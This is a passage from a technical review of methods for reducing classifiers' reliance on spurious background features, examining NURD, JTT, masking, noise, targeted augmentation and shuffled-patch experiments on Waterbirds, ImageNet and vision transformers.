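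The NURD results look roughly like that. Accuracy is in the eighties for every size up to 56, where the content measurement is 73%, and below 70% for intact images, where the measurement is 86%. The whole drop occurs between those two points. Puli and colleagues measured the surviving content at size 112 but did not run NURD there. That run would be more informative about the cause than another comparison among small patches. Larger images or milder shuffles, such as moving only some of the patches, could fill in the rest of the interval.

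The evidence supports the claims that a helper with intact images fails and that a moderate loss of the bird is enough to avoid the failure. It doesn't support the stronger claim that changing the patch size to remove more of the bird steadily increases robustness.

All the NURD figures come from the flipped test, where a classifier scores higher if it learns the background association in reverse. Puli's thesis contains a better check for the 2021 form of NURD, whose helper receives image borders. It plots accuracy on Waterbirds as the relation between bird and background moves step by step away from the one in training. Accuracy drops quickly with ordinary training but not with NURD. The same plot for shuffled helpers would show whether overcorrection accounts for part of the score at some patch sizes.

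### JTT and a weaker background cue

JTT offers a second test of the explanation because its standard version already has a helper trained on intact images. Puli and colleagues compared that version with one whose helper receives shuffled images, using the original Waterbirds data and the settings from the JTT paper. Both models are ResNet-50s, which are larger than the network from the same family used in the NURD runs. Training lasts 300 epochs, but the method uses the helper as it was at epoch 60.

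Plain JTT reached a worst-group accuracy of 86.5%, compared with 72% for ordinary training. With shuffled images for the helper, JTT reached 89.0% at size 14, which did best on the validation data. The rerun of plain JTT appears to be a fair baseline, since *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (2026) lists the method at 86.7%. In the same comparison, methods that use group labels range from 86.5% to 93.5%.

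JTT gained 14.5 points without shuffling, and shuffling added another 2.5. The JTT results have no error bars. Puli and colleagues note, when discussing a text experiment, that JTT is sensitive to its settings and perhaps to the order of the training examples. Their rerun of JTT in that experiment scored 1.3 points below the published figure. The 2.5-point difference could be partly luck, although JTT with shuffling beat plain JTT at all four patch sizes.

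Patch size made almost no difference to worst-group accuracy, which was 89.1% at size 56, 88.9% at 28, 89.0% at 14 and 89.3% at 7. This makes sense because JTT uses only the helper's errors. The background predicts the label correctly 95% of the time and the surviving trace of the bird at most 73%, so the helper should follow the background whenever the two disagree. It then makes nearly the same errors at every patch size, and JTT repeats nearly the same images.

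The results change when the background is a weaker cue. Puli and colleagues built a version of Waterbirds in which the background predicts the label only 75% of the time, while the bird can be used to predict it with more than 85% accuracy in every group. They tuned both versions of JTT over the same range of settings.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, original data | Worst-group accuracy, weaker background cue |
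|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72% | 76.1% |
| Plain JTT | 86.5% | 78.6% |
| JTT, helper trained on shuffled images | 89.0% | 84.6% |

Ordinary training improves, as it should when the misleading cue is less tempting. Plain JTT gets worse by about 8 points and ends up only 2.5 points above ordinary training. The version with shuffled images loses less, and its lead over plain JTT grows from 2.5 to 6.0 points. (The paper's text gives the growth as 0.5 to 4.4 points, which are the smallest leads among the four corruptions it tested.)

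This experiment is the paper's best evidence that losing the bird matters. Plain JTT assumes that its helper, a briefly trained model, learns mostly the background. That assumption should fail when the bird is the stronger cue, because even brief training will then teach the model much about birds. Shuffling weakens the bird and makes the background the stronger cue again. If this explanation is right, shuffling should help more on the modified data, and it did. If shuffling were merely a useful disturbance, there would be no obvious reason for its lead over plain JTT to grow.

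The modified data would also be better for testing whether patch size matters. At size 56, what remains of the bird predicts the label 73% of the time and the background predicts it 75% of the time, so the helper has two cues of almost equal strength. At size 7, the background is clearly the stronger cue. If the explanation is right, small patches should work better than large ones on the modified data, even though they didn't on the original data. The paper reports only one figure for shuffling on the modified data, so this prediction is untested.

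### Later work

There seems to be no replication of either half of the test published in 2025 or 2026, though one could easily have been missed in an appendix. Research on Waterbirds has continued, mostly with other methods, and some of it examines the final classifier more directly than Puli and colleagues did. *Let Samples Speak* uses maps that highlight the parts of an image that contribute most to a prediction. The maps highlight the background for a model with ordinary training and centre on the bird's body for the corrected model. The correction also raises the worst-group accuracy of a small vision transformer from 67.1% to 89.1%.

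These maps concern a different method, so they can't confirm that shuffling the helper's images has the same effect. Similar maps for the NURD classifiers at each patch size, and for the one trained with an intact helper, would indicate whether classifiers with similar scores also rely on the same parts of the image.

### The missing control

The comparison between the intact and the shuffled helper doesn't rule out one other explanation. Shuffling removes much of the information about the bird, but it probably also makes the helper less accurate overall and less confident in its predictions. Lower confidence makes the weights less extreme, so the final classifier learns from more of the training images instead of a handful with very large weights, and this alone could raise OOD accuracy.

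Separating these effects would require a helper that receives intact images but is no more accurate than the one given shuffled images. Researchers could use a smaller network, train it on fewer images or stop its training early, adjusting the setup until its accuracy on the original data is 85%. They should also match the two helpers' confidence, since NURD's weights depend on the probabilities they output.

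Two helpers with equal accuracy can make very different errors. Suppose an experimenter takes the ordinary model, which is 91% accurate, and replaces about 15% of its answers with coin tosses. Its accuracy falls to 85%, but it is still right on about 61% of the exceptions, compared with at most 24% for the helper trained on patches of size 14. NURD should do badly with this noisier helper if the loss of the bird explains the gain. If NURD still reached the mid-eighties, a weaker helper would be enough, and the loss of the bird would explain little of the gain.

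Plain JTT comes closest to this control, since early stopping weakens a helper that receives intact images. It achieves 85% of the improvement that JTT achieves with shuffling on the original data, but only 29% on the data with the weaker background cue. But if a network learns the background before the bird, stopping early keeps it from using the bird, as shuffling does, so early stopping is not a neutral way to weaken a helper. A proper control would require reporting the helper's accuracy on the exceptions as well as its overall accuracy.

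Puli and colleagues did not run a control matched in this way, but they did train helpers on images damaged by random noise and random cropping, neither of which targets the bird's shape.

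## Would any other disturbance do as well?

Puli and colleagues compared shuffling with five other ways of damaging the helper's images. They designed three of the five to remove the object and used the other two, random noise and random crops, as baselines. If the baselines worked equally well, removing the bird would not explain the gains.

### Masks and filters

Central masking sets a square in the middle of the image to zero. On a 224-pixel image, a mask of size 196 leaves a frame 14 pixels wide, or 23% of the area, and a mask of size 112 leaves 75%. Masking works if the object is near the middle and the background reaches the edges. Unlike shuffling, it deletes the bird's pixels and leaves everything outside the square in place.

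Puli and colleagues give a small example in which masking isolates the spurious feature exactly. The label is 1 if two fair coin tosses differ and 0 if they match. The spurious feature is a positive number $z$ whose distribution depends on the label, in a way that varies between settings. The "image" has two coordinates, both of size $z$, and each coin determines the sign of one of them. The label depends on whether the signs agree, so determining it from the signs requires both coordinates. Masking the first coordinate turns $(-2, 2)$ into $(0, 2)$. The remaining sign comes from a single toss, which is independent of whether the coins match, but the size still shows that $z = 2$.

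Frequency filtering represents the image as a sum of waves, ranging from gradual changes in brightness to fine detail, and removes the most gradual ones. Edges and fine texture remain, while large areas of even colour disappear. Intensity filtering sets pixels to zero according to their brightness. In the paper's illustration, every pixel brighter than a threshold turns black.

The argument for both filters comes from chest X-rays, where the heart is a large, bright area with little variation inside it. That argument doesn't apply well to birds, which have no typical brightness and whose sharp outlines should partly survive the removal of low spatial frequencies. So on Waterbirds, the two filters are closer to untargeted damage than their label suggests.

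The table shows NURD's accuracy on the flipped test. For comparison, ordinary training scored 68.0%, NURD with known backgrounds 87.2%, and NURD with shuffled patches 86.9%. For each method except crops, the researchers tried four settings and chose one using validation data.

| Damage to the helper's images | OOD accuracy (± standard error) | Range over all settings | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
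| central mask | 86.9% ± 1.7 | 86.2–86.9% | 98% |
| intensity filter | 86.9% ± 1.1 | 81.2–86.9% | 98% |
| frequency filter | 83.5% ± 1.1 | 80.3–83.8% | 81% |
| Gaussian noise | 82.0% ± 2.6 | 74.1–83.9% | 73% |
| random crops | 73.7% ± 2.0 | one setting | 30% |

The masking result is good evidence for the explanation that Puli and colleagues favour. Masking and shuffling bring the classifier to the same accuracy, though they have little in common except that both make the bird harder to recognise and leave plenty of background. Mask size hardly matters, just as patch size hardly mattered for shuffling. Even the smallest mask, which covers a quarter of the image, gives 86.3% accuracy.

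The intensity filter is harder to interpret. It does as well as masking at one threshold and about five points worse at two others, but nobody has measured how much of the bird it removes at any of them. Until someone shows that the filter removes the bird, its best score can't count as evidence that the gains come from doing so.

### Noise as the hard case

Gaussian noise, a baseline that was expected to fail, adds an independent random number to every pixel value. Puli and colleagues used variances of 0.01, 0.25, 1 and 4, and NURD's accuracy was 75.8%, 74.1%, 78.0% and 83.9% respectively. The strongest noise did better than frequency filtering at any setting, and better than shuffling with patches of size 28. It was three points below the best results in the table, which is less than two standard errors of the difference.

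The paper reports that noise closes 80% of the 19.2-point gap between ordinary training and NURD with known backgrounds. The 82.0% in the main results is 14.0 points above ordinary training, which is 73% of the gap. The 83.9% in the full listing closes 83%, so it fits the stated 80% better. The 82.0% doesn't match any of the four settings in the full listing and may be left over from an earlier round of experiments.

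Puli and colleagues explain the result by the difference in size between bird and background. Water or forest fills most of an image's patches, while the bird's parts occupy a few neighbouring ones. Noise affects every pixel equally, but a model can average it out over a large area, just as repeated measurements improve an estimate.

A rough calculation shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1. Noise with variance 4 has a standard deviation of 2, so a single pixel carries almost no information. The average over $n$ pixels has an error of about $2/\sqrt{n}$. For a background of 40,000 pixels, the error is 0.01, which is easily small enough to tell a blue lake from a green forest. For a detail that fills a 14 by 14 patch, such as a beak, the error is 0.14, and most of the detail is lost. With variance 0.01, the error for the same patch is only 0.007, so weak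 noise should leave the bird recognisable. If the explanation is right, only strong noise should help much, which is roughly what happened.

This explanation is still after the fact. The paper measures how much of the bird survives shuffling, but not noise. Without that measurement, one could easily label a disturbance semantic if it works and generic if it fails, and then no result could count against the claim.

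The missing measurement would be easy to make by training and testing a model on noisy versions of the decorrelated images at each of the four variances. If accuracy stays near 86% at variance 0.01 and drops towards 60% at variance 4, noise helps in the same way as shuffling and masking. If the bird is still easy to recognise at variance 4, noise must help in some other way, perhaps by making the helper less confident and its weights less extreme.

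### What random crops rule out

In the other baseline, the helper receives a random crop of the image, which can be as small as 8% of the area. NURD then scored 73.7%, 5.7 points more than ordinary training. Crops change the images drastically but recover less than a third of the gap, which rules out the simplest version of the rival explanation, that any change to the helper's images would work.

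Crops are a poor test of the subtler version, on which the helper only has to be weak. A crop keeps the arrangement of whatever it contains, so a crop around the bird's head leaves the head intact. Random cropping is also a standard way to improve classifiers, because it gives them more varied training examples. A helper trained on crops may therefore recognize birds at least as well as one trained on whole images. If so, its failure is what the loss-of-the-bird explanation predicts, but it doesn't show what a weak helper would do.

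### The same disturbances with JTT

Noise looks much worse with JTT, which uses only the helper's errors. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the original Waterbirds data and on the version where the background predicts the label only 75% of the time.

| Helper's images | Original data | Weaker background cue |
|---|---|---|
| intact (plain JTT) | 86.5% | 78.6% |
| shuffled patches | 89.0% | 84.6% |
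| central mask | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| frequency filter | 87.2% | 83.2% |
| intensity filter | 87.0% | 83.0% |
| random crops | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 71.0% | 75.9% |
| no helper (ordinary training) | 72.0% | 76.1% |

On the original data, noise removes the entire benefit of JTT. The 71.0% worst-group accuracy is the best result with noise, reached at variance 1. At the other three variances, worst-group accuracy was 0.0%, which means the classifier mislabelled every test image in at least one of the four combinations of bird and background.

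The sequence 0, 0, 71, 0 looks more like a collapse in training than a gradual loss of information, and the design of JTT suggests how one could happen. More than three quarters of the original training images show landbirds. If the noise makes the helper label every image "landbird", its errors are all the waterbirds, roughly 1,100 images, and JTT repeats each of them 100 times. The second model then trains on about 110,000 waterbird copies and 3,700 landbirds, and it can get 97% of them right by labeling every image "waterbird". It would then mislabel every landbird in the test set.

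Puli and colleagues don't say whether this occurred, but the helper's error rate for each type of bird would show whether it did. If so, the zeros reflect a weakness of JTT and provide little evidence about whether noise hides the bird. NURD avoids this failure because its training set has equal numbers of both types and because a helper that is unsure of everything gives every image about the same weight. The contrast between 82.0% with NURD and 0% with JTT is therefore weaker evidence against noise than it appears.

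The filters' performance with JTT also depends on the setting. The frequency and intensity filters each beat plain JTT at one of four settings. Their leads on the original data, 0.7 and 0.5 points, are reported without error bars and could easily be due to chance.

The results with the weaker background cue are more convincing. All four corruptions designed to remove the object beat plain JTT by 4.4 to 6.6 points, each by more than on the original data. Crops and noise only match ordinary training, though they should have helped too if any disturbance were enough. The possible collapse complicates the result for noise, but crops never came near zero on either dataset, so their failure to help is easier to trust.

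### When shuffling would destroy the wrong feature

Puli and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the misleading cue depends on position. They adapted a dataset of handwritten digits, each surrounded by 32 coloured patches, from *Spurious Feature Diversification Improves Out-of-distribution Generalization* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2023).

In the adapted version, each image is 42 pixels wide and has a 0 or a 1 in the central 14 by 14 pixels. The digit predicts the label 75% of the time. In the training data, the surrounding colours follow the central image with probability 0.9 and are otherwise random. In the validation and test data, they are always random. A classifier trained in the ordinary way reached 51.7% accuracy on the test data, barely better than guessing, because it relied mostly on the colours.

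The colour that goes with each digit differs from patch to patch. Red in the top left corner might indicate a 0, while red in the bottom right indicates a 1. Moving the patches around would scramble this pattern, so the helper received images with a masked centre instead. NURD then scored 71.1% with a mask just large enough to cover the digit. A classifier that used the digit perfectly would score 75%, so masking achieved about five sixths of the possible gain over guessing (50%).

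A mask twice as wide gave 70.3%. It also hides some of the colours. The 32 patches around a 14-pixel digit must be 7-pixel squares, so a 28-pixel mask covers 12 of them. The remaining 20 were evidently enough for the helper.

This extends the masking result to a dataset with many spurious features, but it leaves out the most interesting comparison, shuffling, which the researchers considered unsuitable and reported no score for. If the helper needs access to the spurious feature, shuffling should do little better than ordinary training, but if it only needs bad images, shuffling should work about as well as masking. A single additional run would have tested these two explanations. A run with added noise, which leaves each patch in its place, would also have been useful.

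### Stylised images and the shape explanation

The comparisons so far change only what the helper receives. When researchers alter the classifier's own training images, any gain could also come from the added variety, which can improve a classifier even if the alteration removes nothing in particular.

Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) investigated a well-known case in *Does Enhanced Shape Bias Improve Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions?* Earlier work had repainted training photographs in the style of randomly chosen paintings, which keeps objects' outlines but replaces their texture. Networks trained on the repainted images relied more on shape and also coped better with noise, blur, frost and similar damage to test photographs. Many researchers concluded that the networks coped better because they relied more on shape.

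To separate the two properties, the researchers trained networks on images that had one without the other. They used a neural edge detector to turn photographs from 20 ImageNet classes into black-and-white edge maps, which show shape without texture but lack the variety of painting styles. They also repainted the edge maps, and made another set of images by blending the repainted maps with the original photographs in equal parts. Each network trained first on one kind of altered image and then on a mixture of altered and ordinary ones. All the networks reached about 87% accuracy on undamaged photographs.

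To measure reliance on shape, the researchers used 100 images that combine the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They measured robustness as average accuracy over 15 kinds of damage at five levels of severity.

| Training images | Decisions by shape (out of 100) | Accuracy on damaged photographs |
|---|---|---|
| photographs only | 11 | 64.7% |
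| edge maps | 46 | 62.0% |
| repainted photographs | 34 | 77.6% |
| repainted edge maps | 55 | 71.8% |
| edge maps, then repainted photographs | 62 | 71.6% |
| blend of repainted edge maps and photographs | 22 | 79.0% |

Training on edge maps led the network to make four times as many decisions by shape but left it slightly less robust. The most robust network relied on shape less than any other except the one trained on photographs alone. Repainting photographs raised robustness by 13 points, and repainting edge maps raised it by 10. Mummadi and colleagues conclude that varied styles cause the robustness and that greater reliance on shape is a by-product.

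Unequal training weights weaken some of the comparisons. In the second stage, the researchers gave the plain and repainted edge maps a hundredth of the weight of the ordinary photographs, because a larger weight reduced accuracy on undamaged images. Repainted photographs had full weight, so the gap between them and repainted edge maps may partly reflect the difference in weight. The comparison between plain and repainted edge maps is fair because both had the same small weight, and repainting still added 10 points.

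The main pattern also held for larger and smaller networks. With a ResNet-50, for example, robustness was 58.0% for photographs, 52.2% for edge maps and 78.2% for repainted photographs. Styles taken from other photographs worked almost as well as those taken from paintings, so the unusual look of the paintings was not essential either.

As a second measure of reliance on shape, the study tested trained networks, without retraining them, on images whose patches had been shuffled. On images cut into an 8 by 8 grid, a network trained on photographs was 31% accurate and one trained on edge maps was 11% accurate. Both networks also had random style changes applied to their internal features when they trained on photographs. The edge-map network depended far more on the arrangement of the parts but was not more robust. A low score on shuffled images can therefore accompany robustness without causing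 it.

This result shows that when altering the classifier's own images destroys texture and increases robustness, the loss of texture isn't necessarily responsible. It is a weaker objection to the corruption-based versions of NURD and JTT, where the classifier never receives an altered image and so can't benefit from variety. The tests also differ, since blur and frost make an object harder to recognise but don't reverse a misleading association the way the flipped Waterbirds test does.

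A further experiment bears on whether training has to remove the unwanted features. The researchers froze the network trained on photographs, except for the few parameters that rescale and shift its internal features. Adjusting those parameters to blurred images raised accuracy on blur from 43% to 77%. Adjusting them to repainted images raised the number of decisions the network made by shape from 63 to 130 out of 400. The network must already have contained usable features but given them little weight.

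### Randomising the spurious feature directly

Researchers who already know the spurious feature don't need a helper. They can vary that feature in the classifier's training images until it no longer predicts the label. In *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) compared this approach with generic disturbances on photographs of wild animals, microscope images of tissue and recordings of birdsong.

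The first dataset contains animal photos from fixed cameras, and the test photos come from cameras that contributed no training images. The researchers cut out each animal and pasted it onto a background from another training camera. The tissue images come from several hospitals that stain their slides differently, so the researchers randomly varied the stain colour. For birdsong, they pasted the calls into other recordings and varied the volume.

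The table gives results on unseen cameras, hospitals and microphones. The tissue scores are accuracies. The camera and microphone scores are macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms for each species, then averages across species.

| Change to the training data | Animals | Tissue | Birdsong |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 30.2% | 65.2% | 27.8% |
| best generic disturbance | 33.3% | 75.3% | 31.8% |
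| targeted randomisation | 36.5% | 90.5% | 37.8% |

For the animal and tissue images, the best generic disturbance was RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen operations such as rotations and changes of contrast. For birdsong, it was a random filter that removes high or low pitches. In all three cases, the generic method achieved between two fifths and a half of the improvement from targeted randomisation. Generic disturbance therefore does improve OOD performance, but unreliably. For example, CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another and mixes the labels, made the results worse for both animals and tissue.

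Gao and colleagues derive this difference in a linear model. Suppose the training data come from $D$ sites, and $p$ numbers describe how sites differ. Some of these numbers help predict the label everywhere, while the rest are spurious and predict it only because there are so few sites. Let $C$ be the extra error of a model that ignores all of them. With unlimited images from each site, the expected extra error on new sites is

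- at least $C(1 - D/p)$ with no augmentation or a generic one, if $D < p$
- exactly $C$ if the augmentation randomises everything that differs between sites
- at most a constant times $C \log D / D$ if it randomises only the spurious part and $D$ is large enough.

With 50 sites and 505 such numbers, the first bound is 90% of $C$, however many images each site supplies. Generic augmentation doesn't help break a spurious association because it varies things that were never confounded with the label. It did reduce the error in simulations with little data, but it did so by keeping the model from memorising individual examples. A gain from a generic disturbance is therefore weak evidence that the association is gone.

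The second line of the list explains why the score was 34.7% when the researchers pasted animals onto backgrounds from any camera, but 36.5% when they used only cameras that had also photographed the same species. Elephants don't live in Guatemalan forests, so the habitat is useful evidence even at a new site, particularly when the animal is blurred or half hidden. Removing the whole background also removes that evidence. This complication doesn't arise in Waterbirds, which pairs birds with backgrounds artificially.

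These experiments are evidence that not every disturbance of the classifier's images would do as well, but they don't show that the gap will stay large for stronger models. When Gao and colleagues started from CLIP, a large model trained on images and captions, accuracy on tissue from a new hospital was already 96.0% without augmentation, and targeted randomisation raised it by only 1.1 points.

### Generated backgrounds

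Image generators can now replace backgrounds without a stock of other photographs. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (Yadav, Sharma and Yadav, 2026) does this for Waterbirds. Its system automatically finds and outlines the bird, then uses a diffusion model to generate four new backgrounds around it: an ocean, a lake, a mountain landscape and a forest. If all four versions of every image are added to the training set, the share of training images whose background matches the bird falls from 95% to 59%.

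The method then trains the network in two stages. In the first, the network learns to produce similar internal features for the same bird on different backgrounds. In the second, it learns to classify using GroupDRO, which Sagawa and colleagues introduced with Waterbirds. GroupDRO gives more weight to whichever combination of bird and background currently has the highest loss. Worst-group accuracy was 92.5%, compared with 70.8% for ordinary training.

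This gain of almost 22 points should not be credited to the new backgrounds. GroupDRO, which uses the background label of every training image, scored 91.6% in the same comparison without any generated images. The difference of 0.9 points is smaller than the spread between GroupDRO's runs. When the researchers skipped the first stage and used the generated images only as additional training data for GroupDRO, it scored 89.6%, so the new backgrounds alone brought no visible benefit over the group labels.

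The first stage, which is meant to make the classifier's internal features insensitive to the background, added 2.9 points. This gain is relevant to the idea that a classifier improves when its features no longer encode the background. But using the same learning rate throughout the network, instead of smaller ones for the early layers, lowered the score by 6.7 points, so the final score also depends heavily on ordinary training choices. Yadav and colleagues did not test whether the background can still be recovered from the features. They also did not try the generated backgrounds without group labels, which would have isolated the effect of randomisation.

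### A gain from more spurious features

Puli and colleagues borrowed the coloured digits from a 2023 paper that points in the opposite direction. In it, Lin and colleagues argue that a classifier can do better on new data by using more spurious features, as long as those features differ from one another.

Its example has three classes, which are dogs, cows and camels. In the training photographs, the dogs are black and stand on floors, the cows are spotted and stand on grass, and the camels are brown and stand on sand. One network has learned shape and background, and another has learned shape and fur. Both receive a photograph of a brown dog on grass. The first gives "dog" a score of 0.4 and "cow" 0.6, and the second gives "dog" 0.4 and "camel" 0.6, so both are wrong. The average of their scores is 0.4 for "dog" and 0.3 for each of the others, so the averaged prediction is correct. Averaging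 works here because both networks score "dog" on its shape, while the spurious features raise the score of a different wrong class in each network.

The experiment used ten digits with 32 coloured patches. The colours predicted the digit perfectly in training but only 30% of the time in the mildest test. Two networks that differed only in their random starting values scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and averaging their outputs raised the score to 78.6%. With a single spurious colour, averaging helped little because both networks had learned the same cue.

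On data with many misleading cues, combining two networks can raise OOD accuracy by several points even though the combined classifier depends on more of those cues than either network did alone. Waterbirds has one dominant spurious feature, so this is unlikely to be how NURD improves there.

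## Vision transformers tested and trained on shuffled images

Qin and colleagues gave shuffled images to the classifier itself, whereas in the bird experiments only the helper received them. Their classifiers were vision transformers, which already divide every image into square patches. In 2021 they tested trained classifiers on damaged images, trained others only on damaged images, and penalised others for recognising damaged images. They concluded that the features that survive the damage are useful but fragile, and that transformers cope better with new data when training discourages those features. The measurements are convincing, but treating those features as spurious requires an extra assumption, which later work gives several reasons to doubt.

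### How a vision transformer reads an image

A vision transformer first cuts the image into a grid of squares. A common version, ViT-B/16, uses squares of 16 by 16 pixels, so an image of 384 by 384 pixels gives 576 squares. The network multiplies the pixel values of each square by a learned matrix to produce a list of numbers called a token. It then adds a position embedding to each token. The position embedding is another learned list of numbers, different for each place in the grid. There is also one extra token, the class token, which does not correspond to any square.

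The tokens then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called self-attention updates every token with a weighted mixture of all the others, so opposite corners of the image can influence each other from the first layer on. After the last layer, a linear function turns the class token into a probability for each class.

*REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (Kutscher, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes full self-attention as permutation-equivariant, meaning that reordering the input tokens reorders the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. Only the position embeddings carry information about where a patch came from. Shuffling the patches of an image therefore has the same effect as leaving the image alone and shuffling the position embeddings. This equivalence does not hold for a convolutional network, because its filters slide across the borders between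 shuffled patches and pick up edges that were not in the original image.

The equivalence also fails for newer transformers that approximate self-attention to handle long sequences. Kutscher and colleagues found that the accuracy of such models depends on the order in which they process the patches, even when the image is intact. Replacing the usual row-by-row order with a learned one improved accuracy by up to 3% on ImageNet and 13% on a set of satellite images.

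### Trained classifiers on damaged images

For the first experiment, Qin and colleagues took transformers that had learned from ImageNet-21k, a collection of about 14 million photographs, and then from the standard ImageNet set of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested these classifiers, without retraining, on images damaged in one of three ways:

- Shuffling puts the patches in random order.
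- Rotation leaves each patch in place but turns it by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees at random.
- Infill replaces the patches in the centre, where the object usually is, with patches from the border.

People can seldom tell what shuffled images show, but the classifiers scored far above the 0.1% expected from guessing and were often highly confident. ViT-B/16 correctly classified 84.1% of intact images and 57.8% of images whose 32-pixel patches had been shuffled.

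Some of this tolerance comes from the way the network divides images into square tokens. A 32-pixel patch contains exactly four tokens, so shuffling leaves the content of each token unchanged. The borders of 24-pixel patches cut through some tokens. On a 384-pixel image, 320 of the 576 tokens then contain pieces of two or more patches. Accuracy fell to 32.9%, compared with only 9.2% for a comparable convolutional network. Part of the fall may come from the finer scrambling that smaller patches produce. A comparison with aligned 16-pixel patches would separate the two effects.

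All these figures are frozen corrupted accuracy, for which a high value is easier to interpret than a low one. A classifier that names the right class more than half the time must be using information about the class that remains in the shuffled image. But the score doesn't show which information it uses. A shuffled photograph of a dog still contains fur, an eye and some lawn, and ImageNet has no background labels for building a decorrelated test set like the one for Waterbirds.

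The score also doesn't show that the classifier ignores arrangement when the image is intact. Shuffling lowered the score by 26 points, and the classifier may use arrangement when it is available and fall back on local detail otherwise. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025) tested the use of arrangement more directly. The researchers used an image generator to make pairs of pictures from the same 16 patches, so that one arrangement shows, for example, a wolf and the other an elephant. A model gets credit only if it names both objects correctly. With nine categories, guessing succeeds about 1% of the time.

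A ViT-B/16 with ordinary supervised training named both objects in 23.6% of the pairs. Another ViT-B/16, trained with SigLIP to match images with their captions, did so in 77.8%. Their ImageNet accuracies were similar, at 76.4% and 75.0%. Insensitivity to arrangement therefore depends on how a transformer was trained and doesn't follow from its design. The 2021 experiments used only classifiers with supervised training, so their results may not carry over to models like SigLIP.

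Doshi and colleagues also found that one of the better models combines distant parts of the image in a middle layer. The anagram score dropped sharply when each token in that layer could use only its close neighbours, but hardly changed when it could use only tokens farther away. Restricting tokens to their neighbours lowered the score less in the supervised ViT-B/16, as one would expect of a model that depends less on arrangement.

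The same study included BagNets, convolutional networks that can't relate distant parts of an image. One that uses regions at most 33 pixels across identified both objects in only 5.5% of the anagrams but correctly classified 61.3% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The latter figure is close to the 57.8% that ViT-B/16 scored with 32-pixel shuffled patches, although the image sizes differ. Evidently, both kinds of network can classify a large part of ImageNet from small pieces.

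Vision transformers also encode information about shape that shuffling would not reveal. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) trained probes, which are simple readouts of a model's internal features, to separate objects from their background in natural images. Across many transformers, most probes still worked when random textures or colours filled both the object and its surroundings. The features therefore encode shape, but this doesn't establish that the classifier uses it to choose a label.

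### Training on nothing but damaged images

In the second experiment, Qin and colleagues trained a ViT-B/16 from the start on shuffled images with the original labels, then tested it on intact images. This measures how accurately a classifier can label normal photographs if it has learned only features that survive shuffling. The result is not one of the two corrupted accuracies, because the test images are intact.

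The model reached 79.1% accuracy on ImageNet, a surprisingly small drop of 5 points. On ImageNet-R, which contains cartoons and other artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, it lost 17 points, close to half of the baseline's accuracy. Accuracy also fell substantially on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that classifiers often get wrong, and on ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and similar damage. Qin and colleagues conclude that the surviving features are enough for familiar data but unreliable when the distribution changes.

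ImageNet-R is an odd test of this claim because it changes texture by design. A cartoon of a dog, for example, keeps the outline but not the fur, so any classifier that learned mainly texture has to do badly. A test set that kept the fur and changed the pose might have given the opposite impression.

Whether texture is a spurious feature depends on which settings are included. A keeshond's coat predicts its breed in any ordinary photograph, so it is a semantic feature if every setting is a collection of photographs, but a spurious one if the settings include line drawings. The lawn behind the dog is spurious even when all the settings are photographs, because its relation to the label can change from one collection to the next.

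The experiment also changes two things at once, because training on shuffled images teaches the network about texture and prevents it from learning about shape. The loss on ImageNet-R may come entirely from not learning about shape, in which case the texture features did no harm. Testing whether they do harm requires discouraging them in a classifier that can also learn shape.

### Penalising recognition of damaged images

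The third experiment does this. Qin and colleagues call the method negative augmentation. Ordinary augmentation alters an image in ways that preserve its meaning and trains the classifier to give the same answer. Negative augmentation destroys the meaning and trains the classifier to give a different one. The classifier receives each intact image $x$ with its label, as usual, along with a damaged copy $\tilde{x}$. Training minimises

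$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary}}(x, y) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}}(x, \tilde{x}),$$

where $\lambda$ is usually 1.5. There are two main versions of the second term. The uniform loss penalises confident predictions on the damaged copy:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(\tilde{x}),$$

where $K$ is the number of classes and $p_k$ the predicted probability of class $k$. With 1,000 classes, this loss is lowest, at 6.9, when every class has a probability of 0.001. If one class has a probability of 99% and the rest share the remainder, it is about 11.5.

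The distance loss penalises predictions that stay the same:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{neg}} = -\lVert p(x) - p(\tilde{x}) \rVert_2.$$

On the damaged copy, the uniform loss favours an even spread of probability across classes, while the distance loss favours a confident prediction of a different class from the one predicted for the intact image. If the classifier puts all its probability on one class for the intact image, the distance is 0 when it does the same for the damaged copy, about 1 when it spreads its probability evenly, and 1.41 when it puts all its probability on another class.

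The table gives accuracy without and with negative augmentation for several versions of ViT-B/16. The model in the last row was pretrained on the larger ImageNet-21k.

| Ordinary augmentation | Damage and loss | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | rotation, uniform | 77.6 → 78.2 | 6.7 → 7.0 | 50.8 → 52.4 | 20.3 → 21.4 |
| RandAugment | shuffling, uniform | 79.1 → 79.3 | 7.2 → 7.7 | 55.2 → 56.2 | 23.0 → 23.4 |
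| RandAugment | shuffling, distance | 79.1 → 78.9 | 7.2 → 7.5 | 55.2 → 55.6 | 23.0 → 22.6 |
| RandAugment | infill, uniform | 79.1 → 79.2 | 7.2 → 7.8 | 55.2 → 56.4 | 23.0 → 24.0 |
| RandAugment, larger dataset | shuffling, distance | 84.4 → 84.5 | 28.7 → 29.7 | 67.2 → 68.0 | 38.7 → 39.6 |

Nearly all the changes are improvements, and nearly all are smaller than 2 points. The largest gain came on a smaller dataset, CIFAR-100, where shuffling raised accuracy on damaged images from 74.6% to 77.0%. For the last row of the table, the researchers repeated the training four times, and the standard deviations were at most 0.3 points, so those gains are real. To check whether the extra images helped merely by doubling the number processed at each step, they also trained a classifier with twice as many ordinary images per step. It did slightly worse than the baseline.

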